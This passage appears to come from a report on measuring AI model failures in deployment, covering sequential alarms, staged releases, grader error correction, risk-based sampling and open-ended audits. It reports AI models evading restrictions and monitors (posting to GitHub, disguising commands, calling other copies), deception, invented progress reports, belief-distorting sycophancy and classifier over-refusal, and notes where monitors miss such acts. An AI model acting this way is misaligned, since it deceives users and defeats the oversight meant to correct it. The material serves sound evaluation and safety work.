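This is suitable for deciding whether a model invents facts in more than 5% of its answers, but not for rare failures. After a million turns, the margin is still 183 failures per 100,000. Reducing it to 1 per 100,000 would take about 36 billion turns, because the formula doesn't account for how little counts of rare events vary. For rare failures, a developer should use a sequence based on the counts themselves, such as Lindon and Malek's.

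Developers usually monitor several constraints at once, which creates more chances for false alarms. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they are dependent. A developer with 20 constraints could raise a single alarm when the average reaches 20. This approach is slower to detect a single failing constraint, because its e-value would have to reach about 400 if the other 19 were close to zero.

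### Sequential tests on language models

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to detect changes in a model after its developer updates it. The test gives both versions the same prompts and scores their replies for a behavior such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the versions differ and bets on the next scores.

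In a test of the method, fine-tuning removed the safety training from three small models, producing ten altered copies of each. With up to 2,000 replies per test, the method detected even the least changed copies of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. A tolerance setting lets the developer ignore small changes. But the method can miss a change confined to rare inputs, such as a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase. The method needed so few replies in this test partly because removing the safety training had changed the models' ordinary behavior.

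Zhou and colleagues let the tester choose each new case after seeing the earlier results, which would invalidate an ordinary test. Their method tests the claim that the model performs well enough in every group of inputs above a chosen size, and sometimes needs only 20 cases to reach a conclusion. But a pass shows that the model is safe across all these groups only if the tester was good enough to find any weak group that existed.

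The same mathematics can help stop an agent partway through a task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, in which a second model scores the agent's work after each step. E-valuator compares how likely those scores would be in a successful task and in a failed one, and raises an alarm when failure becomes much more likely. It estimates these probabilities from past tasks, so its limit on false alarms is less certain than the theory suggests.

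Related failures can also make a sequential test unreliable. In the betting example, five failures early in one long conversation would turn $1 into about $32 and trigger the alarm, although only one user was affected. For this reason, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends treating a model's replies as connected events. A simple precaution is to count users with at least one failure and set the tolerated rate per user.

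*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested alarms of this type on real streams of forecasts. One kind went off in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. In the main experiment, the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage, and the paper points out that a limit on false alarms doesn't determine how to respond when an alarm goes off. Before relying on an alarm, a developer should run it with the old model in both groups to see how often it goes off. The developer should also decide in advance what an alarm will do. For example, an alarm could stop the release from expanding while people read the failures, and the developer could withdraw the model only if they confirm the problem.

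### Holding back or withdrawing a model

OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model shows how a pause can work at the first stage. The model, which had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, could work alone for very long periods. In one task, employees asked it to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions, however, were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model got around the restrictions on its outside access and submitted its results there.

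After this and similar incidents led to the pause, OpenAI built new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that can pause the work. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something the user would never approve.

To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way. These results are good evidence that the safeguards work on known problems, but weaker evidence about new ones, because the test situations came from past failures.

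OpenAI later extended its pauses to training. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use.

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had used it. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

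OpenAI shelved a model that it said "didn't quite meet the bar", Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Outsiders can't tell from that phrase how high the bar was or how far short the model fell, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. The decision to shelve it was the reverse of the one OpenAI made about GPT-4o, when the company let favorable user ratings override its testers' concerns.

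Canceling a release can be expensive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI's August pause could put it on a different release schedule from its rival Anthropic, which said it didn't need to slow down, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer under such pressure may be tempted to explain away a bad result, so it should set its stopping rule before it sees the data.

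### The dispute over gradual release

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers have to learn from limited use and be ready to withdraw the model. Gradual release can greatly reduce the harm from a failure the tests missed. Suppose a model fails 10 times per 100,000 turns on a service with 10 million turns a day. Releasing it to everyone at once would cause about 1,000 failures a day. If the developer instead started with 1% of traffic and used the sequential test, it would stop the release after about six failures on average.

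But real users experience those six failures, a drawback of canary tests that Lindon and Malek acknowledge. Opt-in testers have agreed to try something unfinished, but users chosen at random may not know they are in a test. If the constraint forbids giving instructions for suicide, tolerating 1 violation per 100,000 turns means accepting about ten replies with such instructions in a stage of 1 million turns. The developer should therefore first test as much as it can with simulated users and replayed conversations.

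Limiting who can use a model doesn't always limit who it affects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission its model had posted on GitHub, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries to the benchmark cited it, including one by another company's model. Here the result was useful research, but a developer also couldn't take back stolen data or a working cyberattack.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the July pause and for publishing its account. But he objected that OpenAI then mostly got better at catching the model's attempts to evade its restrictions, without removing the model's tendency to try. A more capable model with the same tendency might find ways around the monitor too. He argued that gradual release works if the developer uses the failures to find and fix the underlying problem.

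OpenAI added monitoring and also trained the model to follow instructions over longer tasks. But its replay results mainly measured how many bad actions the safeguards caught. To answer Mowshowitz's objection, OpenAI would need to show that the model attempts such actions less often in new situations, without counting the monitor's interventions.

Gradual release is easiest to defend for failures that are fairly common, quick to detect and possible to repair, such as needless refusals. It is much harder to defend for a failure that could kill many people, because the developer might learn about the problem only from the disaster. For that kind of failure, the decision to stop has to come before the first live stage.

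## Measuring failure rates in live traffic

A service with 10 million turns a day produces more evidence in an hour than most pilot tests do in total. Nobody can read it all, so developers rely on automated graders. When failures are rare, even a good grader is wrong about most of the turns it flags.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 turns. The grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the safe turns. A million turns then look like this:

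| | Turns | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 90 |
| Safe turns | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

The grader flags 1% of turns, a hundred times the true failure rate, and only 1 flag in 112 is a real failure.

OpenAI compares this problem to screening for a rare disease. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, also 1 in 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If its detection system wrongly flagged 0.005% of other messages, half of the messages counted in that estimate would be false positives.

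The number of flags is also a poor guide to whether a model is getting better or worse. If the failure rate in the example doubled, the grader would flag 10,178 turns instead of 10,089, an increase of less than 1%. If the grader became slightly stricter and flagged 1.1% of safe turns, the number of flags would rise by 10% even though the model hadn't changed.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

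Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain where it comes from. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and f the share of safe turns that it wrongly flags. The flags come from both groups:

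flag rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models used as graders and adds a confidence interval.

The correction works well for common failures, but for rare ones it is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-flag rate. If the true false-flag rate is 1.01% and the developer believes it is 1%, the grader will flag 10,189 turns per million, and the developer will calculate 212 failures instead of the actual 100. If the true rate is 0.99%, the developer will calculate −12. But when 10% of turns are failures, mistaking 1.01% for 1% changes the estimate only from 10% to 10.01%.

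Measuring the false-flag rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 3.8 million carefully labeled safe turns. A random sample of that size would contain about 380 failures, so the developer could count them directly without using the grader.

Real validation samples are often tiny. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty arises because the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

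Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the correction often gives negative rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether language models recommend products that a catalog doesn't contain. For one catalog, three of the four corrected rates were negative, and the estimate of how often the grader made one kind of mistake was based on three labels.

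### Sampling turns by risk score

A more reliable method, which statisticians call two-phase sampling, uses a cheap automated grader only to help choose which turns to review closely. The grader gives every turn a risk score, and the developer sorts the turns into bands by score. People, or a more careful grader, then label a random sample from every band.

As with strata, the developer weights the results. If it labels one in three turns from a band, each failure it finds there counts as three. The table gives an invented example with a million turns.

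| Risk score | Turns | Turns labeled | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Low | 990,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The 7,000 labels give an estimate of 90 failures per million turns. A simple random sample of 7,000 turns would contain less than one failure on average. The developer doesn't need to know how often the screen is wrong, because a wrong score changes only a turn's chance of selection, and the weighting corrects for that.

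Most of the uncertainty comes from the low band. By the rule of three, 3,000 labels without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 990 missed failures among the 990,000 low-scoring turns. The true total could therefore be over 1,000 per million. The usual formula for the margin of error leaves out this uncertainty because it treats a band without any failures as if its failure rate were exactly zero, so it gives a margin of only about 15 failures either way.

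Lowering the limit to 10 missed failures would take about 300,000 clean labels from the low band. A developer might have a strong language model read that many turns, with people checking everything it flags. The checking is essential because, with 3,000 labels, a single false flag in the low band would count for 330 turns and raise the estimate from 90 to 420.

A developer that skips the low band can badly underestimate the failure rate, because a monitor may flag nothing even when there are many failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used automatically generated conversations to study an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100, the automatic check passed every conversation, while a person who read the transcripts found 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot fix this, because with no flags the corrected rate is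 zero or negative.

The language model that graded these conversations noted a suspected bug in 125 of one set of 220. But it could score only whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalized the order. It filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and cart contents under tone. Whether a conversation passed depended only on crashes and violations of a few fixed rules, not on these scores.

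These conversations were deliberately difficult, so the agent's ordinary customers probably saw fewer of these defects. Still, anyone who looked only at the check's output would have concluded that the agent had no problems.

### A production system at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. User reports can't supply this figure because people don't report every violation they see, and Pinterest found that reports correlated only weakly with its measurements.

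Pinterest gives each post its own chance of selection instead of using bands. That chance is proportional to the post's views times a risk score from the company's existing safety models, with a small minimum so that it is never zero. A language model labels the selected posts, and the system weights each label by the inverse of the post's chance of selection.

In three policy areas, samples selected using the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone. In one of these areas, 50,000 labels a day are enough to detect a 6% change from one week to the next.

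The risk score doesn't have to be very accurate. When Dobi and colleagues made it much less accurate in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the score widened the interval more. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide, because the few violations with low scores then had very large weights.

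Combining bands with score-based selection gives some protection against a bad score. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) compared the methods on several classification tasks. On a breast cancer dataset, selecting by score was slightly worse than selecting at random, but selecting by score within bands was 1.65 times as efficient as random selection. On a handwritten digit dataset where the scores were good, adding bands reduced efficiency from 3.4 to 2.2 times that of random selection.

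Pinterest still has a base-rate problem, because its careful labeler is a language model. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it counts are false. Pinterest writes its prompts mainly to avoid false flags, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. When the measured rate jumps, the company labels the same posts again and sends those with the most influence on the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real.

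### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a language model's labels on a large sample and human labels on a small random part of it. The human labels show how far the grader is off on average, and the method subtracts that error:

estimate = grader's rate on the large sample − (grader's rate on the small sample − human rate on the small sample)

Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested this method on 568 conversations in which experts had judged whether an AI assistant created a security risk. The experts found a risk in 52.5% of the conversations, and a language model found one in 65.5%. In 1,000 simulations with 100 human labels each, the method's confidence intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. Intervals based on the language model's judgments alone almost always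 missed it.

A bad grader makes these intervals wider but doesn't bias them, as long as the human labels are a random sample of the same traffic. A good grader can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. In another simulation, where the grader's labels had a correlation of 0.9 with the human ones, 500 human labels plus 1,000 model labels were as informative as about 1,100 human labels.

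The savings nearly disappear when failures are rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for each method's precision. The table applies them to the example of a model that fails once in 10,000 turns, where people label 10,000 random turns and the grader labels an unlimited number.

| Method | Standard error, in failures per 10,000 turns |
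|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic version | 10 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 11 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | 1 |

The basic version is ten times less precise than using the human labels alone, because the grader's false flags vary by chance far more than the failures do. The tuned version adjusts how much weight the grader gets. In this case each flag gets a weight of about 0.009, and the result is less than 1% better than using the human labels alone.

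Human labels are therefore more valuable when the developer chooses which turns to label by risk score. With 7,000 labels, the standard error in the earlier three-band example would be about 0.6 per 10,000 turns, half that of a random sample of the same size. Nearly all of that error comes from failures hidden in the low band. The developer can also use prediction-powered inference within each band, where failures are more common and the grader's labels more informative.

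Merad and colleagues extend the method to repeated checks. Their software combines each week's human and model labels into a running estimate and raises an alarm when the failure rate is clearly above a chosen limit. Like the sequential tests for staged releases, it controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

### OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of the work its employees gave to coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most capable model. It reviewed all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including tool calls and chain of thought. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

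The monitor caught agents disguising commands to get past other monitors, calling other copies of the model to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an agent that had received the same question hundreds of times began to answer with instructions of its own, including one to delete a folder of security keys. OpenAI said it had found no sabotage or scheming.

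The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported independently. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much the monitor misses. If employees had reported 30 incidents, the monitor could have caught them all and still miss 10% of similar incidents. It could miss a much larger share of the incidents that employees don't notice, such as an agent reading a file it shouldn't. Deliberate attacks on the monitor, by the developer or outside testers, are a better way to find such gaps.

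Using the most capable model as the monitor is risky because, if that model started to scheme, a monitor built on it might not report the scheming. OpenAI runs several monitors over each task, including older models, which reduces this risk if the models don't share the same weakness. But to learn how much the monitors miss, the company needs people to read a random sample of the tasks that none of them flagged, because comparing the monitors only with each other can't reveal what they all miss.

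### Anthropic's classifiers and over-refusal

Anthropic has published more about how often its safeguards block real users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step system for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses very little compute checks the model's internal activity on every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which examines both the request and the reply.

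In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which scores real conversations without affecting them. The smaller classifier passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger one, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The two are probably close. If 10 queries in a million were real attempts to get help with weapons and the system caught them all, 490 of the 500 refusals would still be mistakes. For the same reason, the figure gives almost no indication of how many dangerous replies got through.

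Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for its first system. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of that older design, it refused 0.073% of production queries. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third. The table compares the four systems they tested.

| System | Refusals per million production queries | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team attempts |
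|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 730 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier for requests and replies | 380 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 360 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 500 | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system refused more queries than the two before it, but it took far less compute to run and seems to have been harder to break. The evidence on jailbreaks is limited, since the final system's result rests on a single successful jailbreak. Because the attackers were trying to break the system, Anthropic can't infer from their success rate how often ordinary traffic contains a dangerous reply.

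Anthropic accepted much more over-refusal when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. At first, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to Opus 5, a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it then wrote more detailed rules for the classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of biology queries sent to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests.

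That figure measures how often the classifier intervened, whether or not it was right to. Some of the remaining interventions are intentional, because Fable 5 still doesn't answer questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design that could help with either medicine or weapons. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose to block some harmless requests, this time about hacking, while it worked on more accurate classifiers.

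A developer can measure this kind of over-refusal much more easily than missed failures. The classifier's records contain all the requests it blocked, many of them by mistake, so experts can label a random sample of 400 and estimate the share blocked by mistake to within about 5 percentage points. The experts should also sample requests that the model itself declined, since the classifier's records don't include those.

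### When the grader, the model or the policy changes

A grader's accuracy can depend on which model it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models mark other models' answers to exam questions. On an accuracy index where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect grading, one grader scored 0.53 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on those from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

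The same problem seen with exam answers could easily affect a safety grader. If a new model mentions dangerous subjects more often while still refusing to help, a grader might wrongly flag 1.05% of its safe turns instead of 1%. A developer still using the old correction would see the estimated failure rate rise from 100 to about 660 per million, even though the new model is as safe as the old one.

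After updating the grader, the developer can run the new version on turns that people have already labeled. Dobi and colleagues recommend doing this for every update, because the language models they tested differed by more than 10 percentage points in the share of violations caught. After a change to the model, people also have to label some of the new model's turns.

When a policy changes, the developer needs to relabel some old turns under the new rules to tell how much of any change in the failure rate came from the rules. OpenAI warns that its figures on users in distress may not be comparable over time, because it keeps revising its definitions and methods. The 85% drop at Anthropic came from new rules, but on a chart of classifier flags it would look like a sudden fall in dangerous biology requests.

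Human labels also contain errors. Clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of the replies in OpenAI's review. When failures are rare, even high agreement can be misleading. Two people working for Zhang and colleagues agreed on 90% of the 80 conversations they both labeled. But one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8 of the 16 conversations that at least one of them flagged. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

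Having two people label each turn independently, with a third settling disagreements, would catch more of these misses. The labelers also shouldn't see the automated grader's verdict before they decide. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, which may have made labelers agree with the grader more often.

OpenAI's coding monitor also reads the chain of thought, so it could miss more failures by models that reveal less there, such as GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a monitor catches 90 failures, 60 of them only because of evidence in the chain of thought. If the next model takes the same actions but leaves that evidence out, the measured failure rate will fall by two-thirds.

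A developer can measure how much a monitor relies on the agent's reasoning by running the monitor on the same tasks with and without that reasoning. Where possible, the developer should define failures by what the agent did, such as reading a password file without permission, so that the count doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

### Traffic the developer cannot see

Even a perfect grader measures only the traffic it receives. For example, the failure rates that Williams and colleagues measured don't cover Temporary Chats or business accounts. OpenAI's coding monitor missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but most of that came from agents in custom or local setups, which an agent or employee trying to avoid the monitor would have reason to use.

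When a developer can see only part of its traffic, the overall failure rate also depends on the rate in the hidden part. If the developer measures 10 failures per million turns in the 70% of traffic it can see, and the other 30% has the same rate, the overall rate is also 10 per million. If the hidden part fails five times as often, the overall rate is 22 per million. More data from the visible 70% can't show which is right, so the developer should state which traffic its figure covers.

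For private conversations, a developer could run a grader as each reply is written and keep only the number of flags. This protects users' privacy but prevents anyone from checking whether the flags are correct. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would have a count of 10,089 flags but couldn't find the 90 real failures among them. Some users might agree to donate private conversations for checking, though people discussing suicide or a crime are probably the least likely to agree.

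Businesses that build on a model usually keep their own records of conversations. They could run the developer's grader on those records, have staff label a sample from each score band, and send the developer only the totals. The developer would get a usable failure rate without seeing any conversations, but it would have to trust each business to sample properly and report bad results.

Developers of open-weight models receive no data from copies running on other people's computers. They don't know how many turns these copies produce, how many of those turns are failures, or whether the owners have removed the safety training, so they can't estimate a failure rate for all copies. They can still test the most popular modified versions themselves.

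## Finding kinds of failure that no test was written for

Even if a developer could see all of its traffic, its graders would count only the kinds of failure they were built to detect. Suppose a chatbot starts telling users that it will work on their report overnight, although it can do nothing between messages. Graders for harassment and suicide instructions will give the same failure rates as before, and those rates will be correct. Grading a larger sample would make the rates more precise but would not reveal the false promises.

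To find the new problem, the developer needs an open-ended audit, in which a person or model reads conversations without a fixed list of failures to look for.

### The steps of an audit

The developer draws a large sample of conversations and asks a capable language model what, if anything, went wrong in each one, requiring a quotation as evidence. The model must be able to answer in its own words, or it may file new problems under the wrong heading, as the coffee brand's grader did.

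The developer then groups similar reports. If the auditor flags 1% of 700,000 turns, staff can't read all 7,000 reports closely. But if the reports fall into 60 groups, staff can read 20 from each, or 1,200 in total. They decide whether each group describes a real failure and whether an existing category covers it. Williams and colleagues set rules for the second decision before they looked at the results. Without such rules, staff could assign almost any new failure to a broad category like deception.

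When staff confirm a new kind of failure, they define it, write a grader prompt and check the grader against examples that people have labeled. Running the grader on older conversations can show when the failure began. They also save some of the cases as a regression test and run it on every later version of the model to check that the failure hasn't returned.

### Starting from the user's mood

Most conversations in a random sample contain nothing wrong, so a more targeted search helps. In the method described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI uses reasoning models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsens, check whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and group the problems found. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model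 Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior.

In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant. It wrote code that deleted entire rows and didn't provide a backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. A grader that saw only ChatGPT's reply would probably have passed it, because the mistake became clear only from the user's next message.

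In another case, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to continue instead of continuing. Each reply was harmless, but together they annoyed the user. OpenAI also found ChatGPT promising to work in the background, as in the example above, and then inventing progress reports while the user waited for hours.

The method also reproduced known differences between models. Without being told what to expect, the graders found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. This suggests the graders detect real patterns, although OpenAI already knew about these.

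Stronger graders did better when OpenAI tested them on conversations that human experts had labeled with severity scores from 0 to 7. GPT-5's scores were closest to the experts', followed by those of the older o3 and then the still older o1. GPT-5 was also the best at finding real problems without raising false alarms. But the test contained a higher share of problems than ordinary traffic does, so a larger share of the graders' reports would be false in real use.

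A twofold difference still leaves most failures outside the search. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and these conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation. They would account for only 18% of all conversations with violations. Pinterest's risk scores narrowed the search much more, but Pinterest already knew which violations it was looking for.

### Harmful answers that please the user

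The mood-based method is most likely to miss users who are happy with a harmful answer. The users who liked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o gave OpenAI little sign that anything was wrong.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over important personal decisions. Of the 1.5 million conversations they studied from December 2025, about 76 in 100,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude told users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them.

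Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Most of these users kept believing it, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result.

Ratings were below average when users followed Claude's advice and acted against their own values. Some sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and regretted it at once. A search for worsening moods would probably find many of these cases, but fewer of the cases involving false beliefs.

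The ratings cover whole conversations, so they don't prove that users liked the harmful part. They also don't measure users' moods. Someone who becomes convinced that their neighbors are spying on them may thank the chatbot while growing more frightened, and OpenAI's graders might notice the fear.

The method can also miss harm to other people. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The graders found the conversation only because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. In another, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The graders flagged that conversation because they mistook the distress in the message for the user's own, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

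An agent working alone may have no user to react to it. Developers should therefore also audit a random sample, and perhaps a separate sample of conversations in which users are unusually grateful or agree with everything the model says.

### What an audit can rule out

If an audit finds nothing new, the developer can calculate an upper limit on how common an undiscovered kind of failure could be. Williams and colleagues registered a method for doing this before they examined GPT-5.4's real conversations. They assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds of failure and that their audit would discover any that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any that was more common than the limit.

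Dividing the 5% among 10 kinds of failure leaves 0.5% for each. The limit is therefore the failure rate at which a sample of N turns has only a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than 10 cases:

P(fewer than 10 cases in N turns) = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

For rare events, this happens when the expected number of cases is about 20. With about 700,000 turns, the limit is

20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000 turns

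The audit found no new kind of failure. But a kind of failure whose rate is at this limit would still occur about 29,000 times a day on a service with a billion turns a day. The table shows how the limit depends on the number of cases needed to recognize a new kind.

| Cases needed in the sample | Expected cases at the limit | Limit per 100,000 turns | Possible cases a day at a billion turns |
|---|---|---|---|
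| 1 | 5.3 | 0.76 | 7,600 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.9 | 29,000 |
| 50 | 70 | 10 | 100,000 |

The assumed number of new kinds of failure matters much less. Increasing it from 10 to 100 raises the limit only from 2.9 to 3.4 per 100,000.

Some failures OpenAI already tracks are rarer than this. GPT-5.2 broke the rules on extremism about 0.8 times per 100,000 turns. A new kind of failure at that rate would appear, on average, between five and six times in 700,000 turns, so the audit could easily miss it. Lowering the limit to 1 per million would take about 20 million turns.

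The weakest assumption is that the audit discovers any behavior that appears 10 times. If the auditor detects each case only half the time and still needs 10 detections, the limit doubles to 5.7 per 100,000. If the auditor classifies the behavior as normal, the audit sets no limit, however large the sample. This could happen when the auditor and the audited model come from the same developer and had similar training.

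Williams and colleagues tested their audit on only one new kind of failure, calculator hacking, so there is little evidence for this assumption. A developer could run the same kind of test on every failure it knows about, by giving the auditor conversations that contain the failure and checking whether it reports the problem unprompted. These tests should include rare and subtle failures, since an auditor that finds only the obvious ones may miss the next new kind.

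The audit also happens after some of the harm has occurred. Williams and colleagues planned to sample conversations from 7 to 21 days after release, so a new failure could have affected users for weeks before anyone identified it. Auditing replayed conversations before release avoids this delay for the failures that replay can reproduce.

### Summaries of how people use a model

Anthropic's Clio groups conversations by what people are doing, without looking for failures in particular. One language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out personal details (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024, *Clio*). The system groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and description. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

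These summaries can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections and when it released a model that could operate a computer.

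Clio can also find gaps in existing safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared its ratings with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations with sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

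But Clio normally discards small groups to protect privacy. If the minimum is 50 conversations, the last row of the table applies, even if everything else works perfectly. Grouping by topic can also hide a failure that occurs across many topics, such as inventing progress reports. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by using Clio to group descriptions of what Claude and the user did.

For its own safety investigations, Anthropic keeps the small groups and lets a few authorized staff trace them to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behavior is absent.

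Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, three outside institutions used it in 2026 for their own studies. Wider access makes privacy more important, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found that such systems can leak personal information despite their protections.

*Urania* (2025) describes a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can change the results only slightly. This protects users better, but it also means the summary will almost certainly omit a failure that affects only one person.

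### Complaints, court cases and incident databases

A single complaint can reveal a new kind of failure, including one whose harm occurs after the conversation ends. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) discusses two cases that ended in legal rulings. A New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline didn't allow, and a tribunal held the airline liable. Both answers looked plausible, so an auditor would have had to check them against court records or the airline's policy to know they were wrong.

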